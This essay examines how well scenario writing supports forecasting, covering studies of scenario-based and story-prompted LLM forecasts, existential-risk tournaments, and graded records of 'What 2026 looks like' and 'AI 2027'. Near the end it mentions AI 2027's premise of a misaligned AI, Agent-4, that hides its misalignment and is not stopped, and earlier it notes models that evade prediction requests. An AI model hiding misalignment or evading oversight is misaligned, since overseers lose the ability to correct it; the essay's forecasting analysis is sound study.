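*Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis* (Wicke, Dhami and colleagues, 2019) examined the forecasts people make while writing scenarios, without being asked for any. In December 2015, the researchers asked 40 students in Turkey to imagine that the government had banned Syrian refugees from entering the country. The students had just learned a brainstorming technique, and each wrote three to six scenarios for the following six months. Each student's first scenario contained between zero and 17 forecasts.

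A decision by the Turkish government a few weeks later let the researchers check the forecasts. On average, 45% of the outcomes occurred within six months, and students who made more forecasts were neither more nor less accurate. The researchers counted a forecast as wrong if they could find no reliable report that it had come true, so the real figure may be higher.

It is hard to tell whether 45% is good. The forecasts ranged from vague ones about unemployment to specific ones about intervention by Vladimir Putin's government, and getting half of the specific ones right would be far more impressive. The study also had no group that made forecasts without writing scenarios. Many of the scenarios got high marks for plausibility, coherence and completeness, but the forecasts in them were still wrong more often than right.

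Decision quality is harder to measure than accuracy, because a good decision can turn out badly. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf tested the effect of scenario planning on decisions in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013). They found that it improved decision quality and reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described as gains or losses. Scenario planners usually promise benefits like these rather than better forecasts.

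The fishery experiment described earlier supports the same conclusion. But some decisions depend on probabilities. For example, whether to delay a powerful AI system by a year might well depend on whether the risk is 1% or 20%.

### Asking AI to forecast through a story

Researchers can test language models on hundreds of questions with and without a story, which would tire people. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models 334 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, along with summaries of news articles. All the events occurred after the models' training data ended.

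Under the direct prompt, the models considered factors that might raise or lower the probability, gave a range and then chose a number. Under the narrative prompt, they wrote a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which the election forecaster Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discussed what had happened. Lu told the models that the two experts were never wrong, because without this instruction some scripts had them sighing over a failed prediction.

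Eleven of the 12 models did worse with the story. The best direct forecaster, OpenAI's o3, worsened from a Brier score of 0.135 to 0.199 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the story, it did slightly worse than the older GPT-4o did without one. Only Qwen3-235B improved, from 0.192 to 0.187. On another 130 questions, for which Lu had collected the news on the day each question opened, 10 of the 12 models did worse with the story.

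Stories made two versions of Claude far too cautious rather than overconfident. These models gave about a 50% chance to events that happened 80% of the time.

Pham and Cunningham (2024), an earlier study that Lu describes, reached a more favourable conclusion. It found that GPT-4 was good at predicting winners at an awards ceremony when it told a story about a family watching the show. One theory was that fiction drew out relevant information that direct questions did not. That could help with a model that tends to refuse or evade requests for predictions, but Lu's models answered direct questions readily, so a story had less room to improve their forecasts. Award winners are also easier to predict than the political, economic and scientific outcomes in Lu's questions, because awards have a short list of nominees and widely reported favourites.

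Lu's comparison is strong evidence against that narrative prompt, but it can't isolate the effect of storytelling. The direct prompt asked the models to weigh considerations on both sides, while the narrative one put them in a world where the answer was already known. In the experiments on imagination, assuming an outcome and then explaining it also seems to be what raises people's confidence. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle the task differently. For now, someone who uses AI to help write a scenario should probably ask it for the probabilities separately, before it starts the story.

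### Forecasts for 2100

None of the accuracy results come from questions like those raised by the end of *AI 2027*. The Good Judgment Project's questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. Tetlock's 2005 book covered longer-range forecasts and found that accuracy fell as the time horizon grew, but Tetlock and colleagues note that it had no direct evidence on whether forecasting beyond three to five years is futile.

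One study used forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about slow-moving subjects such as national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons. Accuracy fell faster on the topics where expertise had given no advantage even in the shorter term. This suggests, as a rough test, that if AI specialists can't beat well-informed outsiders on next year's questions, there is little reason to trust their forecasts for 2050 more than the outsiders'. The test is less reliable for AI because the study deliberately chose things that rarely change.

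When outcomes are too far away to check, researchers can still test whether discussion reduces disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, tried this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how 169 superforecasters and experts spent months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

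The two groups had read each other's arguments, yet their estimates still differed about eightfold. This doesn't show which group was right, and the superforecasters' record on questions lasting a few months is only modest evidence of their accuracy over 78 years. Agreement wouldn't have shown that they were right either, since groups can converge on a mistake. Still, the result makes it less likely that a detailed enough discussion will settle the matter.

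The institute then organised a smaller project, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks looking for the sources of their disagreement. Neither side moved much. The worried group ended with a median estimate of 20% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were closer, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity and the worried group giving 40%.

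Much of the disagreement is about speed and what happens over the next few decades. Comparing scenarios may help the two sides find the step where they disagree, as Kokotajlo hopes, but it doesn't establish how probable that step is.

### Turning scenarios into questions

Some forecasters want to combine scenario planning with probability forecasting so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. According to Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020), scenarios offer what the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn called "ersatz experience" of situations without clear precedents. Probability forecasts, by contrast, can be scored.

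Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose a way to connect scenario planning with forecasting. Planners often choose two important uncertainties, take the extremes of each and describe the four worlds that result. They then use "backcasting", assuming that one of these worlds has arrived and working out how it came about. Scoblic and Tetlock suggest adding forecasting questions about early signs that the world is moving towards one scenario or another. Forecasters answer with probabilities, which they update as news arrives.

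Having forecasters judge a scenario's early signs would correct some of the faults in scenario exercises. They could judge each sign without reading the whole story, so they would be less likely to be swayed by it. Good forecasters would also start from similar past cases. Planners would learn within a year or two whether their favourite scenario was still on track, instead of favouring whichever one matched the latest headline.

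The hard part is finding questions that bear on the final outcome. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this century and wonders whether AI will make AI research three times faster by 2030. They put the chance of that at 25%. If it happens, their estimate of a catastrophe will rise to 25%, and if it doesn't, the estimate will fall to 5%. These numbers are consistent, because

$$0.25 \times 25\% + 0.75 \times 5\% = 10\%$$

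This is an informative question. A question about next year's AI chip sales might move the same person's estimate only from 10% to 11%, however easy it is to score.

The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method called conditional trees for finding informative questions. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), it interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which events would most change their views on AI risk, which produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would change their own forecasts of human extinction by 2100. By this measure, the new questions due to be settled by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

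The ninefold improvement is large, but it depends on what eight people expected to learn. They could be wrong about how they will react, and a question that changes many minds could still change them in the wrong direction. The answers to popular questions may also have been so uninformative that improving on them ninefold was fairly easy. In the project with worried and sceptical participants, one of the best questions was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the groups.

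A simple calculation helps to explain why the gap is so stubborn. Suppose that a sceptic in the earlier example puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, rising to 2% if AI research becomes three times faster and falling to about 0.7% if it doesn't. The two people start 9 points apart. A "yes" leaves them 23 points apart, and a "no" leaves them about 4.3 points apart. If both give "yes" a 25% chance, the average gap they should expect is

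$$0.25 \times 23 + 0.75 \times 4.3 \approx 9$$

which is no smaller than today's. As long as two people agree about how likely each answer is, neither can expect the answer to bring them closer on average. They need questions whose answers they predict differently, so that one of them will be surprised.

Rival scenarios could supply such questions. If a worried forecaster and a sceptic each wrote a story about the next five years, they could list the first events on which the stories conflict and put probabilities on them. Tetlock and colleagues recommend something similar, with opposing schools of thought negotiating reputational bets and public scorecards encouraging the losers to honour them. The AI Futures Project's contest for alternative scenarios drew few entries and even fewer good ones, so the main difficulty may be persuading sceptics to write scenarios.

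## How detailed AI scenarios have held up so far

Sceptics have written few scenarios, so most of the scenarios that can be graded come from people who expect fast progress. The two that have been graded most fully are *What 2026 looks like*, which Kokotajlo posted in August 2021, and *AI 2027*, which came out about 20 months ago. The period that the first one covers is almost over.

### Thirty-five predictions from 2021

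In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a forum user picked out 35 statements from Kokotajlo's sections on 2022, 2023 and 2024 that could reasonably count as predictions.

| Grade | Predictions for 2022 | For 2023 | For 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | **19** |
| Ambiguous or partly correct | 1 | 4 | 4 | **9** |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | **7** |
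| All grades | 9 | 10 | 16 | **35** |

The last column here adds up the yearly figures. The original table has 8 and 6 where this one has 9 and 7, so the original leaves out two predictions.

In Kokotajlo's post, 54% of the predictions were fully correct and 20% were wrong. Accuracy fell for later years, from 7 out of 9 for 2022 to 7 out of 16 for 2024. The record is still impressive, because he published the post more than a year before ChatGPT came out and offered it as one plausible path.

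The grader also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). All the clear misses were rated at least 3, so Kokotajlo didn't get any easy predictions badly wrong. Three predictions impressed the grader most: that AI companies would earn back their training costs within a year or so, that nobody would train anything substantially bigger in 2024, and that the largest training run by then would use about $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

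These grades are rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author on *AI 2027*. For the prediction about the largest training run, the grader cited a model trained with less than a tenth of the predicted computing power. A commenter pointed out another 2024 model that came much closer.

Kokotajlo reviewed the post himself in his 2026 interview with Collier. He had expected language models to progress from predicting text to chatting, then to writing notes to themselves before answering, and then to working as agents. He had also imagined "bureaucracies" of AIs that call on one another and check each other's work, which developers now build as agent frameworks. He had picked 2026 as the year of the AI assistant. He says he made these predictions by asking what companies would obviously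 try next with the technology they had, and that he was somewhat lucky with the exact years.

His biggest mistake was about propaganda. He thought AI-driven persuasion and censorship would split the internet so much that American liberals and conservatives would use separate technology by 2026. He also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but the shortage got worse. And he thought companies would produce agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used coding, mathematics and web research. He told Collier he should have done more rough arithmetic on the business case, since it costs a lot for an AI to process video and a chatbot that plays Minecraft wouldn't bring in much money.

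Some of his predictions were too cautious. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he says the actual number is already in the billions.

Both reviews suggest that Kokotajlo was better at predicting what AI developers would build than how society would respond. This is a bad sign for the later parts of *AI 2027*, which depend on decisions by governments and company boards as well as on technology.

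### The pace of *AI 2027*

If a scenario has the right events in the right order but everything happens six months late, marking each date right or wrong would make it look worthless. The AI Futures Project therefore grades *AI 2027* mainly with a pace multiplier, which it explains in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). A multiplier of 1 means that reality is on schedule, 2 means it is moving twice as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. In its simplest form,

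$$\text{pace} = \frac{\text{time the scenario allows for some amount of progress}}{\text{time the progress actually takes}}$$

Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months. Dividing the predicted time by the actual time gives a pace of 2/6, or about 0.33 times the scenario's.

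In February 2026, the group estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the pace *AI 2027* had predicted. Coding ability was one of the slower measures. *AI 2027* had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $20 billion, compared with a predicted $18 billion.

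The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. The group first averaged within categories such as compute and revenue, then combined the categories, which gave 58–66% depending on the method. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that the seven compute predictions are exactly on schedule, and that the other eight, two in each of four categories, are running at half speed. The two averages are

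$$\frac{7 \times 1 + 8 \times 0.5}{15} \approx 0.73 \qquad\qquad \frac{1 + 4 \times 0.5}{5} = 0.6$$

The group preferred to average by category because it is less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. This choice seems reasonable, and it gave the authors a lower grade than the alternative would have.

The choice greatly affects the dates. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 84%, it would start around May 2027 and end in mid-2028. The group then changed its own estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow down.

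For some predictions, it isn't clear which version to grade. By February, the length of task that AI could complete in METR's tests was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the project's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve that the authors had shared with readers.

The estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research has a different problem, because the group later revised its estimate of the starting point. Suppose forecasters think that AI already makes research 1.2 times as fast and predict 1.4 by the end of the year. They later learn that the real figure was 1.0 at the start and 1.2 at the end. The figure rose by 0.2, as predicted, but the measured pace is zero because the year ended at the level where they thought it had begun. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that a revision like this was the main reason for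 the very low score on this measure. Elsewhere, the AI Futures Project has said that this arguably makes the grade too harsh.

### From 65% to "after all"

The authors changed their forecasts several times in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI had improved at coding faster than they expected. Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

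In August, the AI Futures Project regraded the scenario and put the pace at 70–90%, with 75% as a working figure. The group had changed what it was grading, so the new figure doesn't necessarily mean that progress had sped up since February. Dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, would have raised the grade. The group also dropped the compute predictions for late 2025, which may have lowered the grade because they were mostly on schedule.

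The August review also found some clear misses. In *AI 2027*'s section for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and pours computing power into them, which apparently hadn't happened. The leading company in the scenario can also withstand elite criminal hackers by then, which the group thought real companies couldn't yet do. But the group judged that China's best models were about seven months behind America's, close to the six months in the scenario.

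By then Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was November 2027, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Lifland's was January 2030, with an 80% range of June 2027 to October 2070. Kokotajlo found it striking that three forecasting methods, based on task length, coding speed and revenue, had independently given him similar dates, but he chose the inputs for all three, which made them less independent. The group also admits it may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views.

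The group also announced in August that its forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This is a sensible thing to forecast, but it will make the forecasts harder to grade. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic's chief executive called in September for the industry to slow down. If companies slow down and a predicted date passes, people could argue over whether the forecast was wrong or its condition wasn't met.

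On 5 November, METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its AI. Benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and it attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI itself.

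Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) worked out what this meant for *AI 2027*. They estimated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have, which put this part of the story five months ahead of schedule. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher, able to replace a company's entire human research staff, to arrive in 2027. Their headline was that the intelligence explosion will "after all" happen that year.

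The April 2025 scenario came closer to this result than the team's formal modeling in August, which had 16 months more data. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration this large by November. The August review had also rated AI's contribution to research as far behind schedule. Three months later the same group rated it five months ahead, so a single grade on this measure isn't very reliable.

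The METR result has limits too. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists others that METR points out: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report leaves out too much. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said the public debate needed far more concrete evidence.

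Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from different data. He uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google on the work AI actually does there. In these figures, AI completes much shorter tasks than *AI 2027* projected, and the gap widened between June and October 2026. Naam and METR could both be right, because they studied different companies and because AI may be improving much faster on well-specified tasks than on messy ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a middle position in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

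The AI Futures Project had not published a new overall grade by 18 November, so 75% remains its latest.

### Forecasters who wrote no story

A score of 65% or 75% is hard to judge without knowing how others did. The best available comparison is the 2025 AI forecasting survey, in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped analyse the results.

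| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks (RE-Bench; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Everyday computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
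| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey forecasters did well on several benchmarks without writing a scenario. Both they and *AI 2027* overestimated scores on SWE-bench. The forecasters missed by about seven points over the whole year, while *AI 2027* missed by more than ten within a few months.

*AI 2027* predicted revenue much more accurately than the survey did. Its forecast for OpenAI was within about 10%, while the survey's median forecast for three companies combined was barely half the true total. But the survey gave forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the real total by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, so a better starting figure might have brought them to $19 billion. That would still have been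 far too low, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

Both the scenario writers and the survey respondents overestimated how much the public would worry about AI, which the AI Futures Project calls its biggest predictive error. The two groups probably made similar mistakes because they had similar views. The survey recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media account about AI, and half its respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

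The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, provides a longer record. It has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts since 2018, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its rate of full hits is 48%, slightly below the 54% for *What 2026 looks like*, which looked up to three years ahead. But the State of AI Report makes about ten falsifiable predictions each year, while the 35 statements from Kokotajlo's post include vague ones such as "The hype is building", which can raise a forecaster's hit rate considerably.

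Forecasters at the company FutureSearch studied the *AI 2027* team's models in 2025 and expected slower progress. They thought research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention would cause delays, and their median date for a superhuman coder was 2032. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) describes how Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague moved towards this slower view during 2025. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their forecasts by about a year and a half, and FutureSearch's author shortened his to 2031. Superhuman coders arrive in March 2027 in the scenario, so it is too early to say which side was closer.

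Forecasters who don't write scenarios have also moved in the same direction. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, members of a regular survey panel expected AI to have more impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

### Reasons to discount the grades

The AI Futures Project graded its own work, and self-graders can be lenient without meaning to be. But it published a spreadsheet of its judgements and preferred the less flattering average, so there is little sign of serious bias. Independent graders also have to make judgement calls. One person with no connection to the project tracked 53 predictions from *AI 2027* and counted 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, and only four as behind. Another 13 were classed as "emerging", a category that lets a grader avoid marking a prediction as behind when it hasn't come true. The same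 person wrote that most of the capability predictions were running late.

Many claims in a story are too vague to grade consistently. Kokotajlo predicted that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024. The 2025 grader listed this among the most impressive predictions, but Collier told the grader that some companies had trained bigger models. Whether the prediction was right depends on what counts as "substantially" bigger. When the grader asked OpenAI's o3-mini model to list the predictions in the same post, it missed many but found two valid ones that the grader had overlooked. Both the number of predictions in a story and the percentage that came true are therefore partly matters of opinion.

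Readers can also match events to a scenario too generously. In *AI 2027*, the leading AI company sidelines or fires some employees who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch compares this to the US government's 2026 decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop some of its limits on military use. The political logic is similar, but a government blacklisting a company differs from a company firing its staff. A reader who counts this as a correct prediction would probably have accepted many other events too.

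Some of the predictions were easy. The AI Futures Project admits this about a passage on how companies write down rules for their models' behaviour, which was already true when *AI 2027* came out. Other predictions looked only a few months ahead. In *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a reader found that essentially everything the scenario had predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and concluded that progress was only about a month behind. A commenter pointed out that the scenario had appeared in April, so a month's delay meant progress was already 20–25% slower than predicted.

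People also choose which old scenarios to grade. *What 2026 looks like* gets attention because it did well, while few people look back at the other stories from the AI Impacts workshops of 2021. If 20 people each write a scenario and each has a 10% chance of looking impressive by luck, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

This objection is weaker against *AI 2027*, because Kokotajlo and his coauthors were already well known when they published it and many people were waiting to see whether it would fail. That makes it a fairer test of Kokotajlo's forecasting ability than his first scenario. So far, events have roughly matched his predictions but happened later than he expected.

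None of this shows whether writing a story helped Kokotajlo make better predictions. He had worked at OpenAI and followed AI closely for years, so he might have done equally well with a plain list. To find out, someone would need to compare him with similarly knowledgeable forecasters who spent as long on the same questions without writing a scenario. The survey respondents made their forecasts earlier, with older data, and probably spent far less time on them.

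### The later steps

FutureSearch's author became more confident in the later parts of *AI 2027* after seeing the early parts come true. Some increase is reasonable, but it should be smaller if people who reject the later parts would also have predicted the early ones.

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that AI will soon improve itself at explosive speed. They think the results of 2025 had a 60% chance of happening if that view is right and a 40% chance if it's wrong. After seeing those results, they should raise their estimate to

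$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.4} \approx 27\%$$

If the results had been ten times as likely under the first view as under the second, the estimate would rise to about 71%. Most of the graded predictions seem closer to the first case. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later, so the year's results are weak evidence for either view over the other.

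METR's finding is more informative because it concerns AI speeding up AI research, without which *AI 2027* would not reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Many sceptics doubted that this speed-up would come so soon, and few would have predicted a doubling at Anthropic by autumn 2026. Yet the acceleration could still level off, and METR said it wasn't confident in its conclusion that there would be no major bottleneck in the next 12 months.

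The scenario's most alarming conclusions also require that Agent-4 be misaligned and good at hiding it, that a committee keep using it, and that no other AI or government manage to stop it. OpenAI's revenue and coding scores are weak evidence about any of these. Kokotajlo's list of what remains includes large groups of agents working together, AI that keeps learning while in use, and entirely new designs for AI systems.

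The later predictions in other detailed AI forecasts can't be graded yet either. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, also predicted AGI by 2027 and an intelligence explosion soon afterwards. *Situational Awareness: a two year scorecard* graded many of the essay's early claims and found AI revenue well behind the forecast, but it marked AGI by 2027 as "open" and the intelligence explosion and superintelligence as "pending".

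### A challenge to critics

The AI Futures Project invited readers to counter *AI 2027* through a contest for alternative scenarios. In effect, it asks critics who list the scenario's mistakes for an equally detailed scenario of their own that has proved more accurate. Kokotajlo also told Collier that "sensible moderates" have repeatedly been wrong about AI over the past decade, though he accepts that a few people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AGI too soon.

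The challenge is fair insofar as accuracy is relative. Progress at 75% of the predicted pace sounds like a failed forecast only if someone else's forecast was closer, and many critics never made one. Someone who in 2025 expected AI to have no noticeable effect on AI research for decades was probably further off than *AI 2027*, even though nobody has calculated a pace multiplier for them.

Critics can show that they know better without writing a scenario of their own. Those who think a scenario's details are guesswork have good reason to leave them out, but they can still give dates and numbers for the points they dispute, as FutureSearch did. If superhuman coders arrive in late 2027, *AI 2027* will have been wrong by several months and FutureSearch's original forecast by more than four years. If they arrive in 2031, FutureSearch's forecast will have been much closer.
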